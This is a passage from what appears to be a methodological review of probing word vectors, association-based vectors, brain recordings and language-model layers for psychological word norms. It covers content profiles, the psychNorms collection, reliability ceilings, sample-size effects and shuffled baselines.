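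Patterns can also mislead, because they include anything that covaries with the target. If pleasant words tend to be frequent, the second number in the example covaries with valence and appears in the valence pattern, even though it encodes only frequency.

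## Building a content profile from hundreds of ratings

A single R² gives little information about a representation. Suppose a valence probe scores 0.5 on one set of word vectors and 0.4 on another. The first set may capture emotion better, or it may come from more text and score higher on everything. Probes for other norms help decide between these explanations. If the second set scores 0.2 higher on age of acquisition, the first set isn't simply better on every norm.

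A content profile is the list of a representation's held-out scores, one for each norm. For representation *i* and *n* norms, Hussain and colleagues write it as

$$\psi_i=[R^2_{i1},R^2_{i2},\ldots,R^2_{in}]$$

Their method, which they call representational content analysis, fits a probe for every norm and compares the resulting profiles. It works even for representations that have no dimensions in common, such as vectors from web pages and from brain scans, because their profiles cover the same norms in the same order.

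### Earlier profiles with 65 attributes

Several smaller profiles use ratings that Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016) collected for *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*. They had people rate 535 words from 0 to 6 on 65 attributes of experience, such as colour, pain, duration and happiness. They chose attributes for which neuroscientists have described specialised processing in the brain. "Dog" averaged 5.4 for vision and 0.4 for cognition, while "love" averaged 0.8 for vision and 4.5 for cognition.

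Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, predicted these ratings from eight sets of static vectors and from ELMo and BERT. They used partial least squares to predict all 65 ratings from the same 30 weighted sums of each vector's entries. They left out one word at a time, predicted its ratings, and computed a rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings for each attribute. The average correlation was between .69 and .77 for the real vectors and −.01 for random ones.

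Attributes related to thinking, causes and social life were among the easiest to predict, and those related to space and time were among the hardest. Among attributes of the same kind, predictions were much better for "fast" than for "slow", and better for negative emotions than for positive ones. BERT's profile closely resembled those of the static vectors. However, Chersoni and colleagues took BERT's vectors from its output layer, and Tikhomirova and Wulff later found that the final layer never had the highest selectivity for any norm.

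Chersoni and colleagues also computed a correlation for each word across its 65 attributes, and random vectors reached .20. Qiu, Hsu and Chersoni (2023), in *Collecting and Predicting Neurocognitive Norms for Mandarin Chinese*, found a more extreme result with similar ratings from Chinese speakers. With random vectors, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, reached a correlation of .51 per word but −.02 per attribute. Some attributes get higher ratings than others for most words, and a probe can learn this without any information about the words. A content profile avoids this problem because each of its scores compares different words on the same norm.

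The Mandarin profile resembled the English one, with cognition the easiest domain and space and time among the hardest. Ridge regression predicted the attributes best, scoring .49 with fastText vectors, compared with .36 for the random forest and .40 for a neural network. Qiu and colleagues searched for the network's best settings and ended up with a version that has no nonlinear step. It could compute only weighted sums, so its score is not evidence about nonlinear probes.

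### The psychNorms collection

Hussain and colleagues wanted profiles with more norms and more words. They screened 3,056 articles that contained relevant keywords and found 181 norms. They added 97 from SCOPE, an existing collection of word data, and the 65 attributes of Binder and colleagues. After removing duplicates, they had 292 norms, which they published as psychNorms. The Binder attributes cover only 535 words, while the largest norm covers 79,671.

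They sorted the norms by hand into 27 categories. These include familiar ones such as valence, concreteness and frequency, as well as ratings of how alive or human-like a word's meaning is and how much it concerns goals or needs. One category is how often people paired a word with "this" rather than "that".

Most norms are numerical, and for these Hussain and colleagues used ridge probes, choosing each penalty by nested cross-validation. Some, such as part of speech, consist of categories instead. For these they used logistic probes with the same kind of penalty and scored them with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

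$$R^2_{\text{McF}}=1-\frac{\sum\log p_{\text{probe}}(y)}{\sum\log p_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

Here *p*<sub>probe</sub>(*y*) is the probability the probe gives a word's true category, and *p*<sub>base</sub>(*y*) is how common that category is. With two equally common categories, a probe that always gives the true category a probability of 0.8 scores 1 − log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.68. The score is the usable information as a share of the initial uncertainty.

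The two scores have different scales, so a representation that scores 0.3 for both part of speech and valence doesn't necessarily encode them equally well. Comparing two representations on part of speech is still fair. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) used a third measure, rank correlation, to report how well ridge regression predicted valence, arousal and other ratings from English word associations. A rank correlation doesn't depend on how far ridge has shrunk the predictions, so it can't go into the same profile as an R².

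Hussain and colleagues left out any score based on fewer than 20 test words. With five-fold cross-validation, this rule still allows scores from about 100 words, with only 80 for fitting each probe, so some entries in a profile are much less certain than others. Some entries are also missing, so two representations' scores for a category may be medians over slightly different norms.

### The 26 representations

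Hussain and colleagues profiled representations from three kinds of data. To limit computation, they kept only words that appear in at least one norm and in at least one behaviour or brain representation.

| Data | Representations | Words in each | Examples of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 | 32,800–44,400 | web pages, news, Wikipedia, Twitter, subtitles |
| Behaviour | 10 | 534–36,900 | word associations, similarity judgments, ratings |
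| Brain | 6 | 579–7,490 | fMRI, EEG, recordings of single neurons |

The "text" representations that the study compares with behaviour are ten sets of older word vectors, none of which comes from a large language model. Nine are static vectors from methods such as fastText and GloVe. The tenth, morphoNLM, comes from a 2013 neural network that Hussain and colleagues describe as recurrent, and it also gives each word a single vector.

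The most successful behaviour representation uses free associations. People see a cue word and respond with the first words that come to mind. The Small World of Words project has collected about 3.6 million responses to more than 12,000 English cues. Hussain and colleagues turned them into vectors in three steps:

1. They counted the responses in a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response.
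2. They replaced each count with a number that shows how much more common the response is for this cue than for cues in general:

$$\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{p(\text{response}\mid\text{cue})}{p(\text{response})}\right)$$

3. They used singular value decomposition to compress each cue's long row into a shorter vector.

Suppose "winter" makes up 20% of the responses to "cold" but 0.1% of all responses. The ratio is 200, and its natural logarithm is 5.3. A popular response such as "money" gets a 0 for every cue where it is no more common than usual.

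The brain data come from people reading or listening to sentences. One set contains eye movements, which Hussain and colleagues counted as brain data because they expected eye movements to reflect attention more than meaning. To get one vector per word, researchers had to decide which part of a recording belonged to which word, for instance by assuming a four-second delay for fMRI, and then average over the word's occurrences.

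### What similarity analysis leaves out

Before making the profiles, Hussain and colleagues compared the representations using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each representation, they computed the cosine similarity between the vectors for every pair of words. They then computed the rank correlation between the similarities in one representation and those in another. A high correlation means that words close together in one representation tend to be close together in the other. The method works even if the representations have different numbers of dimensions.

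However, it gives only one number for each pair of representations, which can't show what they have in common or where they differ. For example, "kitten" is pleasant and concrete, "wasp" is unpleasant and concrete, "joy" is pleasant and abstract, and "grief" is unpleasant and abstract. Suppose representation A stores both valence (pleasantness) and concreteness as 1 or −1, B stores only valence, and C stores only concreteness.

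| Pair | Similarity in A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitten, wasp | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| kitten, joy | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| kitten, grief | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| wasp, joy | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| wasp, grief | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| joy, grief | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The rank correlation is 0.5 both between A and B and between A and C. Nobody could tell from these correlations that B lacks concreteness and C lacks valence. With enough words of these four kinds, probes would show the difference, because B would score 1 for valence and 0 for concreteness, and C the reverse.

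Researchers who use similarity analysis often need a second step to find out what people and models share. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compared language models with people's judgments of which word is the odd one out. The correlation was above .5 for the static vectors fastText and word2vec, and lower for BERT and GPT-2. As a second step, the study made comparisons with concreteness, word frequency, word length and spelling, and attributed the alignment mainly to concreteness.

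Hussain and colleagues found these average correlations between representations:

| | Text | Behaviour | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | .41 | .20 | .09 |
| Behaviour | .20 | .22 | .03 |
| Brain | .09 | .03 | .12 |

They also identified the three representations most similar to each one. For text, 97% of these neighbours were other text representations. The figure was 93% for behaviour and 50% for brain data. Choosing neighbours at random would give 36% for text and behaviour, and 20% for brain data. They concluded that the kind of data matters more than the algorithm that turns it into vectors. The figure for behaviour may be high partly because three of its ten representations use the same associations.

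In the table, brain data have the lowest average similarity to the other two kinds of data, and behaviour is more similar to text than brain data are to either. The table therefore doesn't support another conclusion by Hussain and colleagues, that behaviour is the most distinct kind because text is more similar to brain data than behaviour is.

### Profiles for text, behaviour and brain data

For the profiles, Hussain and colleagues dropped two of the behaviour representations, one because it had too many missing values and the other because it covered too few words. The median R² was .38 for text, .22 for behaviour and −.04 for brain data. The text representations scored similarly, with the middle half between .36 and .41. For behaviour, the middle half ran from .08 to .36, so some behaviour representations were nearly useless and others almost matched text.

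The result for brain data is about what a probe would get if it had learned nothing. A probe that always predicted the average rating of its 132 training words would score about −0.04 on average on 33 test words, because R² compares its errors with those from predicting the mean of the test words, which isn't available during training. The probes therefore found no psychological information, but this doesn't show that the brain has none. There were few words relative to the number of dimensions, and the recordings were noisy. People also processed whole sentences, so the method of extracting single words may have lost a lot of information. Hussain and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about other kinds of brain data.

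Comparing text and behaviour is more informative. This table compares the best text representation with the best behaviour representation in each category and shows the largest differences in R².

| Text ahead | Difference | Behaviour ahead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | .27 | Dominance | .15 |
| Part of speech | .27 | Motor | .09 |
| Familiarity | .19 | Goals and needs | .08 |
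| Visual lexical decision | .18 | Arousal | .08 |
| Naming (reading a word aloud) | .16 | Valence | .07 |

Several of the norms on the left are related to how common a word is. The method of building association vectors probably explains part of the gap. About 100 people responded to each English cue, common or rare, so the total for a cue's row doesn't depend on how common the word is.

*The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* counted how often people gave each word as a response to any cue. Except for first-graders, this total correlated with lexical decision response times at between .5 and .6, more strongly than word frequency in German subtitles did. Association data therefore contain useful information about how common words are, even though it may be hard to recover from the cue vectors.

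Behaviour's lead on emotional norms may come from responses that evaluate the cue. The ten most common responses in the Dutch associations include the words for "pain", "tasty" and "beautiful", and when many people give a response like these, they are almost rating the cue's valence. In ordinary text, pleasant and unpleasant words often appear in similar contexts, as in "a good film" and "a bad film", so their vectors can be similar.

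### Sensorimotor ratings on both sides

One of the behaviour representations consists of ratings of how strongly people experience a word's meaning through six senses and with five parts of the body. psychNorms has categories for sensory and motor ratings, which very probably include some or all of the same data. Hussain and colleagues do not mention removing the overlap. If a target is also one of the numbers in the vector, a linear probe can score nearly 1 by copying it, which would show only that the ratings predict themselves.

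The problem could affect behaviour's .09 lead on motor norms, because that comparison uses whichever behaviour representation did best. It matters less for sensory norms, where behaviour had no large lead. It doesn't explain the results for dominance, arousal and valence, which are not among the eleven ratings.

Binder and colleagues' attributes would have caused the same problem, because they served as both a representation and 65 of the targets. But Hussain and colleagues dropped that representation for covering too few words, so it affected only the similarity analysis.

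### Unequal vocabularies

Text vectors cover more words than most behaviour vectors, so their probes usually had more ratings to learn from. Hussain and colleagues therefore regard the behaviour vectors' leads as conservative estimates. This is reasonable with respect to training, but the test words also differed, and R² depends on how widely their ratings vary. With an average squared error of 0.5, a probe's R² is 0.50 if the ratings have a variance of 1 and 0.75 if the variance is 2. If the cues in the association project vary more in valence than other words do, the cues' vectors could get a higher R² for equally large errors.

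The solution is to use the same words for every representation. Only the words that all the representations share remain, so the probes have fewer ratings to learn from. Hussain and colleagues limited the words this way in their second comparison, in which they combined representations.

### Does behaviour add anything to text?

Hussain and colleagues tested whether associations contain information that text vectors lack by concatenating each word's text and association vectors and fitting a probe to the result. Outperforming text vectors alone would not be enough to show that associations add such information, because adding a second set of text vectors can also raise the score.

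Suppose two sets of vectors each store valence plus a random error, and the error varies as much as valence does. A probe on one set then has an R² of 0.50. If the errors in the two sets are independent, a probe on both can average the two values, which halves the variance of the error and raises R² to 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. The second set has helped without containing a new kind of information. (Adding random numbers would not help, because they don't predict the ratings of held-out words.)

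Hussain and colleagues therefore compared combining text and behavioural vectors with combining two sets of text vectors. They used the two best sets of text vectors, which came from Google News and a large collection of web pages, and the best word association vectors. The table shows the median difference in R² for the categories they single out. All of these differences were statistically significant.

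| Text plus behaviour ahead | Difference | Text plus text ahead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | .08 | Visual lexical decision | .06 |
| Arousal | .07 | Age of acquisition | .04 |
| Valence | .05 | Familiarity | .04 |
| Emotion | .04 | Frequency | .04 |
| Goals and needs | .04 | Semantic diversity | .04 |
| Motor | .03 | | |
| Social and moral | .03 | | |

Text plus behaviour was ahead in 11 of the 27 categories, counting small differences. Chance could produce one or two significant results in 27 tests, but is very unlikely to produce twelve. This comparison did not use the sensorimotor ratings, so the gain for motor norms, though small, is more trustworthy than the earlier lead of .09.

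The control accounts for differences in vocabulary and the general benefit of adding a second source, but not for how similar the sources' errors are. Two sets of text vectors probably have similar errors because they come from similar text, while association vectors probably have different ones. If the errors in the two text sets had a correlation of 0.8 in the example above, text plus text would score only 0.53, while text plus associations would still score 0.67, even if the associations represented valence no better than either set of text vectors did.

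The test shows only that associations improve the predictions for these norms more than a second set of text vectors does. Hussain and colleagues describe the gains as "unique psychological variance", which is a stronger claim. There is some further evidence that associations represent dominance, arousal and valence better, because behaviour alone already predicted them better than text alone did, though the vocabularies were unequal in that comparison.

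The gains also don't show that text lacks this information. A large language model also learns from text, and a linear probe might decode dominance and arousal more easily from its hidden states than from static vectors. Repeating the test with hidden states instead of static vectors would show whether associations still improve the predictions.

### The German associations

The German study ran a similar comparison on a smaller scale. It used 55 people's responses to each of 5,877 cues to build association vectors, and probed both these and the fastText vectors for the same nine norms.

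| Vectors | Numbers per word | Mean R² | Range across norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 300 | .67 | .50–.82 |
| Associations | 300 | .60 | .40–.76 |
| Both | 600 | .72 | .55–.85 |

Text was ahead mainly because of a few norms, especially concreteness and age of acquisition. The latter agrees with the English results.

The order changed when the task was to predict people's judgments of how related two words are. The cosine between two association vectors correlated with these judgments at .73 on average, compared with .49 for fastText and .52 for BGE-M3, a more recent text model. One possible reason is that a probe can give more weight to the directions that predict a norm, while a cosine gives each direction a fixed influence. If fastText vectors contain a lot of variation that is irrelevant to relatedness, that variation may lower the cosine's correlation with the judgments.

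The German study takes the combined score of .72 as evidence that associations contain information that fastText vectors lack. The researchers limited the association vectors to 300 numbers so that both sources would have equal weight, but they didn't compare the result with a combination of two text sources. In the English data, combining two sets of text vectors also tended to improve the scores, so part of the German gain of .05 over fastText may come from adding a second source of any kind. The researchers could have tested this by compressing the BGE-M3 vectors they already had for German words to 300 numbers, joining them to the fastText vectors, and checking whether R² rose by less than .05.

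## When a difference between two probe scores means something

A difference between two probe scores the size of the German study's .05 gain can come from something other than the representations, such as noise in the ratings or differences in how many words the probes learn from and how many weights they fit. A researcher therefore needs to know how much these factors can change a score before explaining why one score is higher than another.

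### The reliability ceiling

Suppose a word's value in a norm, *y*, is the sum of two parts. One is *t*, the average rating that the whole population would give, and the other is *e*, an error that depends on which people happened to rate the word. If the two are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the norm. The norm's reliability ρ is the share that isn't noise:

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

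A perfect probe would predict *t* for every word. It would still miss *e*, because the accidents of who took part in a rating study leave no trace in a word's vector. Its mean squared error is therefore Var(*e*), and the highest R² it can expect is

$$R^2_{\max}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}=\rho$$

A norm with a reliability of .80 thus caps R² at about .80, although a lucky set of test words can produce a slightly higher score. The correlation between predictions and ratings is capped at the square root of .80, about .89.

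If a second panel of the same size rated the same words, its averages would correlate with the first panel's at .80, because both contain noise. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) treats this correlation as the highest a noiseless model could be expected to reach. That is too low, because only the human ratings would then contain noise, and the model could reach .89, the square root of .80. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares a model's scores for concepts with human ratings, uses the square root, as does *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026). In the speaking study, the average of 80 raters' fluency scores had a reliability of .979, so a perfect model could correlate with it at .99. A single trained rater correlated with it at only about .62, so beating one rater is much easier than reaching the ceiling.

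The usual way to estimate reliability is to divide the raters into two random halves and correlate the halves' averages. The result describes a panel half the size of the real one, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts it:

$$r_{\text{full}}=\frac{2r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

Some norms are published without the individual ratings. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study of emotional responses to images, shows how to estimate reliability from each item's average, standard deviation and number of raters. Suppose the item averages have a variance of 1, and each item has 20 ratings with a standard deviation of 2. The noise in each average then has a variance of 2²/20 = 0.2, so the reliability is (1 − 0.2)/1 = .80.

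This table gives published reliabilities for several norms that Tikhomirova and Wulff used as targets.

| Norm | Source | Coefficient | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | Warriner and colleagues | split-half | .914 |
| Dominance | Warriner and colleagues | split-half | .770 |
| Arousal | Warriner and colleagues | split-half | .689 |
| Experience through taste | Lancaster norms | Cronbach's alpha | .96 |
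| Action with the head | Lancaster norms | Cronbach's alpha | .85 |
| Lexical decision time | British Lexicon Project | intraclass correlation | .82 |
| Lexical decision accuracy | British Lexicon Project | intraclass correlation | .96 |

Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019) report the Lancaster figures in *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*. They had about 18 people rate each word on each sense and about 19 rate it on each part of the body. They first discarded sets of responses with poor agreement, which raises the coefficients somewhat. The British figures appear in *Simplified Chinese lexicon project* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), with results from that paper's own lexical decision experiment with Chinese characters.

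### Correcting a profile for noise

*Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* reported correlations of .73, .67 and .58 for probes on Warriner and colleagues' three norms. Squaring each correlation and dividing by that norm's reliability gives the share of predictable variance that the probe captured. The last column assumes that the published reliabilities are uncorrected correlations between half-panels, which would make the full norms' reliabilities .955, .870 and .816.

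| Norm | Squared correlation | Divided by published reliability | Divided by corrected reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | .53 | .58 | .56 |
| Dominance | .45 | .58 | .52 |
| Arousal | .34 | .49 | .41 |

Noise explains between half and all of the gap between valence and dominance. It doesn't explain why arousal comes last, so noisier ratings are at best part of the reason for arousal's low score. *Visual Affect Analysis* came to a similar conclusion about images. The best model reached at least 98% of the ceiling for valence but only 56–68% for arousal. The paper used the correlation between half-panels as the ceiling, which is too low, so the real shortfall for arousal is larger.

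Correcting for reliability can also reverse which of two norms scores higher. A norm with an R² of .60 and a reliability of .70 has a corrected score of .86, while one with an R² of .70 and a reliability of .95 has a corrected score of .74. Hussain and colleagues mention reliability as a possible reason their representations predicted valence and dominance well but word naming and auditory lexical decision badly. Reliability can't be the whole reason, since dominance is among the less reliable norms in the table above.

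Dividing by the reliability corrects for noise in the test ratings, but not for the worse weights caused by noise in the training ratings. The reliability estimate is also uncertain. For Wang and colleagues' response times, the split-half method gave .70 after the Spearman–Brown correction, and an intraclass correlation for the same data gave .87. An R² of .60 would be 86% of the first ceiling and 69% of the second.

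*Emotion Representation Mapping for Automatic Lexicon Construction (Mostly) Performs on Human Level* (2018) rescales reliabilities to a common panel of 20 raters before comparing them. This helps show which properties people agree on most, but a probe's ceiling depends on how many people actually rated the words.

High reliability also doesn't mean that a norm measures what its name suggests. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) reports split-half correlations of .99 for valence, .98 for arousal and .96 for dominance, with only about eight raters per word. Warriner and colleagues had more than twice as many raters and got lower figures. The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Warriner and colleagues asked people how a word made them feel, while Mohammad told raters to choose the answer that most English speakers would agree with and dropped anyone who scored below 80% on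 control questions with fixed answers. People agree more easily about the common opinion than about their own feelings, so Mohammad's norm has a higher ceiling, but it measures a slightly different property.

Some of what is reliable in a norm may also be specific to one study. Response times from the British Lexicon Project and the English Lexicon Project correlate at .68, so neither can predict the other with an R² above .46. The British times have a ceiling of .82, but a language model has no obvious reason to represent the habits of those particular participants. *When the meaningless make sense*, a Spanish norming study, found corrected reliabilities of .90 for valence and .82 for arousal. Its ratings correlated with those of earlier Spanish norms at .93 for valence but only .75 for arousal, so arousal ratings seem to vary more between studies.

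Two representations tested on the same norm and the same words have the same ceiling, so we can tell which is ahead without correcting their scores.

### More words, more dimensions

Even a noiseless norm gives different scores depending on how many words the probe learns from. Let *R*²<sub>∞</sub> be the score that a linear probe would reach with unlimited training words. For an unpenalised probe with *p* weights and *n* training words, the expected held-out score is approximately

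$$R^2\approx 1-(1-R^2_\infty)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

if the vectors follow a normal distribution. The fraction at the end is the price of estimating the weights from limited data. This table shows the expected scores when *R*²<sub>∞</sub> is .60.

| Training words | Vectors of 300 numbers | Vectors of 1,024 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | .36 | no unique solution |
| 1,600 | .51 | −.11 |
| 3,200 | .56 | .41 |
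| 12,800 | .59 | .57 |

At 3,200 words, the wider representation scores .15 lower even though an ideal probe would do equally well on both. A ridge penalty reduces this loss in score, often by a lot, but doesn't remove it. A fair comparison therefore uses the same words for both representations and preferably includes a learning curve for each, with the probes refitted on 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 words. If one curve is still rising steeply at the end and the other has levelled off, the gap between them is weak evidence about what the representations contain.

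Probe scores also depend on which words are tested. To keep 58 norms comparable, Tikhomirova and Wulff selected 9,966 words covered by as many of the norms as possible. Half of these words are among the 9,201 most frequent in a 57,214-word list from American film subtitles, and 52% are nouns. Norms tend to include well-known words, so the scores describe how well probes can recover the properties of fairly common words, and may not hold for rare ones.

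### Ten models, layer by layer

Comparing layers within a single model avoids most of the problems above, because the layers all have the same width and a researcher can probe them with the same words and ratings. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared layers in five encoders (BERT Large, RoBERTa Large, DeBERTa-v3 Large, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3) and five decoders (Mistral-24B, Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B). In an encoder, unlike a decoder, a token's hidden state can also draw on the words after it.

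The 58 targets are the norms in psychNorms that each cover more than 4,600 words. The ten models have 360 layers in total, counting the vectors that enter each model's first layer as a layer. With 58 norms and three ways of extracting a word's vector, there are 62,640 scores, each averaged over 50 fits. The main measure is selectivity, defined here as the R² on the real ratings minus the R² on shuffled ones.

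The extraction method mattered about as much as the choice of model. Putting the word in context, whether in the fixed question or in 50 sentences from the web, raised median selectivity by 0.112 and median R² by 0.106 compared with the bare word. All 58 norms improved. Averaging over 50 sentences did slightly better than the fixed question, but Tikhomirova and Wulff doubt that the difference justifies running the model 50 times per word. Averaging would help any probe by cancelling whatever is particular to one sentence, but a single question about the word's meaning gave most of the benefit without it. The models therefore seem to make these properties more readable once a word has any context.

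Context also changed how scores varied across layers. Scores for bare words rose to sharper peaks in later layers, while selectivity with context stayed at 80–90% of its peak through large parts of the network. A researcher who probed only bare words might conclude that a model represents valence in one region, even though valence is readable almost throughout the same model when the input is a sentence. The pattern also differed between models, with a broad plateau in RoBERTa Large and a sharp peak in the middle layers of Qwen3-32B.

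The final layer never had the highest selectivity for any norm, which matters in practice because people often take word vectors from it by default. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that the last layers rearrange information for the model's training task, such as predicting the next token, and stress that a property can become harder to read without being lost. In decoders, the last fifth of the layers averaged 0.07 below the best layer in selectivity and 0.051 below it in R².

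### Which properties peak first

A plateau makes the single best layer a poor summary, since tiny differences decide which layer wins. Tikhomirova and Wulff therefore also computed a centre of mass for each norm:

$$\mathrm{COM}=\frac{\sum_\ell \lambda_\ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}$$

Here λ<sub>ℓ</sub> is a layer's position, from near 0 at the bottom of the model to 1 at the top, and Δ<sub>ℓ</sub> is its selectivity minus that of the least selective layer. For example, a four-layer model with selectivities of .40, .60, .60 and .50 has Δ values of 0, .20, .20 and .10. Its centre of mass is (.50 × .20 + .75 × .20 + 1 × .10) / .50 = .70.

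Frequency and other lexical properties had earlier centres than valence, concreteness and social meaning. The models largely agreed on this order. With vectors averaged over 50 sentences, the rank correlation between any two models' lists of centres was above .30, and between models of the same type it reached more than .70. The agreement persisted when Tikhomirova and Wulff left out the norms computed from text, so it isn't due to frequency alone. The agreement was weaker with bare words.

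The differences in depth are between averages over broad curves. Frequency can have an early centre and still be easy to read at the top of the model, and a late centre for valence doesn't mean that the lower layers lack it. Many of the 58 norms also overlap, so their positions in the order are not 58 separate findings.

### What subtracting a shuffled score does

Hewitt and Liang point out that accuracy on their control tasks cannot exceed the share of test tokens whose words also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. In a word norm that share is zero, so a probe can't do better than chance on shuffled ratings.

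The shuffled score therefore measures something other than memorising, as follows from the definition of R². When the predictions are unrelated to the test ratings, the expected squared error is the variance of the ratings plus the spread of the predictions around the mean. This gives

$$R^2_{\text{shuffled}}\approx-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

The study's lowest shuffled score was −0.58, which means the probe fitted so much noise that the variance of its predictions was 58% of the variance of the ratings. Subtracting that baseline from an R² of .60 would give a selectivity of 1.18, which can't be a share of variance because it is greater than 1.

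Some compensation is arguably justified, because overfitting also lowers the real score. If the shuffled score is −*v*, the formula for the effect of limited data gives an unpenalised probe a real score of *R*²<sub>∞</sub> − (1 − *R*²<sub>∞</sub>)*v*. Subtracting the shuffled score then gives *R*²<sub>∞</sub>(1 + *v*), which is too high. If two layers would both reach .60 with unlimited words, but probes overfit much more on layer B, this correction would make layer B appear better.

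| Layer | Shuffled R² | Real R² | Selectivity | 1 − real error ÷ shuffled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −.01 | .60 | .61 | .60 |
| B | −.58 | .37 | .95 | .60 |

Layer A has the higher R² and layer B has the higher selectivity, although the two layers are equally good. The last column divides the errors instead of subtracting the scores, which correctly gives both layers the same value. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) uses this ratio, which it calls probe error reduction, to measure how well probes predict the locations and populations of cities and countries.

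The ratio is exact only for unpenalised probes, and it can be badly misleading. When Liétard and colleagues predicted the populations of 249 countries with a lasso probe, GPT-2 had the largest error of six models on the real populations, but also the best error reduction, .372, because its error on the shuffled populations was so large.

The choice of measure matters most for the encoders in Tikhomirova and Wulff's study. The last fifth of these encoders' layers contains 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by R². An even spread would put 20% there, so these layers seem unusually poor places to look for psychological properties when judged by selectivity, and rather good ones when judged by R². The average drop from the best layer is small on both measures, at 0.054 in selectivity and 0.027 in R².

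Other results don't depend on the measure. The last fifth of decoder layers contains only 0.86% of the best layers by selectivity and 0.52% by R², and the gain from context holds under both measures. The order of the properties probably does too. Shuffling removes whatever distinguishes one norm from another, so the shuffled score at a given layer should be nearly the same for all norms. Subtracting it shifts every norm's curve by a similar amount, which could move the best layer more for norms with flat curves but is unlikely to produce the whole order.

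Reporting R² and the shuffled score separately would be simplest. The shuffled score is still a useful check. If it's clearly above zero, test ratings have probably leaked into the training data, and if it's far below zero, the penalty is too weak. Mehrafarin and Konstas gave each control probe the same penalty as the real probe, so that the two differ only in their labels. If the shuffled probe's penalty is tuned separately, it will usually be stronger, and the shuffled probe will overfit less than the real one.

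A shuffled baseline does not show why a probe succeeds. Suppose a valence probe worked only because pleasant words tend to be frequent. Shuffling the ratings would destroy their relation to frequency too, so the probe would be as selective as if it had detected valence itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property, but in this case it would reflect only word frequency.

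### Baselines that rule something out

Probing an untrained copy of the model, which has the same architecture but random weights, shows how much of a score is due to training. The untrained copy still splits words into the same tokens, so "kindness" and "sadness" may share a token and therefore part of their vectors. That alone could help a probe predict word length or part of speech, and norms related to them. If the trained model scores .55 and the untrained one .10, training accounts for most of the score. If the untrained model scores below zero, it makes more sense to compare the trained model with zero, since a probe can always score about zero by guessing the mean. Otherwise this baseline would have the same fault as the shuffled baseline.

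Comparing a trained model with one whose weights are all random tests whether training contributed anything. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, so their comparison tests only what training added in those layers. Either comparison is worth repeating with the probe trained on fewer words, because Hewitt and Liang cite work by Zhang and Bowman in which this made trained and random representations easier to tell apart.

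To test whether a probe's score depends on the representation, a researcher can fit one regression on word frequency and length, another on the vectors, and a third on both. Suppose they predict lexical decision times with an R² of .35, .50 and .52. The vectors then add .17 to what frequency and length explain, and this gain is the part of the score that reflects the representation's other content. In Wang and colleagues' data, the logarithm of a character's frequency correlated with standardised response times at −.40, so log frequency alone explains 16% of the variance. For valence, the simple predictors would probably explain less, and the vectors would add correspondingly more.

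Static word vectors are a more demanding baseline for claims about large language models. Liétard and colleagues found that word2vec, a static method from 2013, predicted the coordinates of cities about as well as BERT. With linear probes, the error reduction was .498 for word2vec, .454 for the smaller BERT and .555 for the larger one. When the probes were small neural networks, word2vec beat all five language models. Someone who tested only the language models might have credited their layers with geographic information that word co-occurrence already provides. Tikhomirova and Wulff's study includes a similar baseline, because the vectors entering the first layer are close to static. However, those vectors come from the models' own training and may be worse than good fastText vectors.

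Shuffling can also control for a known nuisance variable if labels are shuffled only among examples that share its value. Mehrafarin and Konstas knew that hidden states from early in a chain of reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so their probes might have learned only to recognise positions. They therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept the relation between position and success but removed any other relation between the states and success. All 50 of their main probes had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

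The equivalent for a norm is to group words of similar frequency and length into bands and shuffle the ratings within each band. The shuffled ratings still depend on frequency, so a probe can score above zero on them. The difference between the probe's scores on the real and shuffled ratings is the part that frequency and length can't explain. But overfitting still lowers the shuffled score, so the regression with simple predictors is easier to interpret when the nuisance variables are few and easy to measure.

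A random split may put "happy" and "unhappily" in the training set and "happiness" in the test set. The probe can then do well by recognising the stem, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes recognised words they had seen before. Holding out whole word families, so that all words with the same stem are on the same side of the split, prevents this. A stricter version holds out whole categories, such as all animals or all illnesses. If a valence probe's score collapses on illnesses it has never seen, it had learned which topics are unpleasant, not a general direction for valence. A small drop is expected anyway, because the test words are less like the training words.

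### Uncertainty for a whole profile

A profile with hundreds of scores should show which differences could be due to chance. Each of Tikhomirova and Wulff's averages combines 50 estimates, which are far from independent because their training sets overlap. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets of 3,200 words share 2,400, and two separate draws of 4,000 words from a list of 9,966 share about 1,600. Dividing the standard deviation of the estimates by the square root of 50, as one would for independent measurements, therefore understates the uncertainty in the scores.

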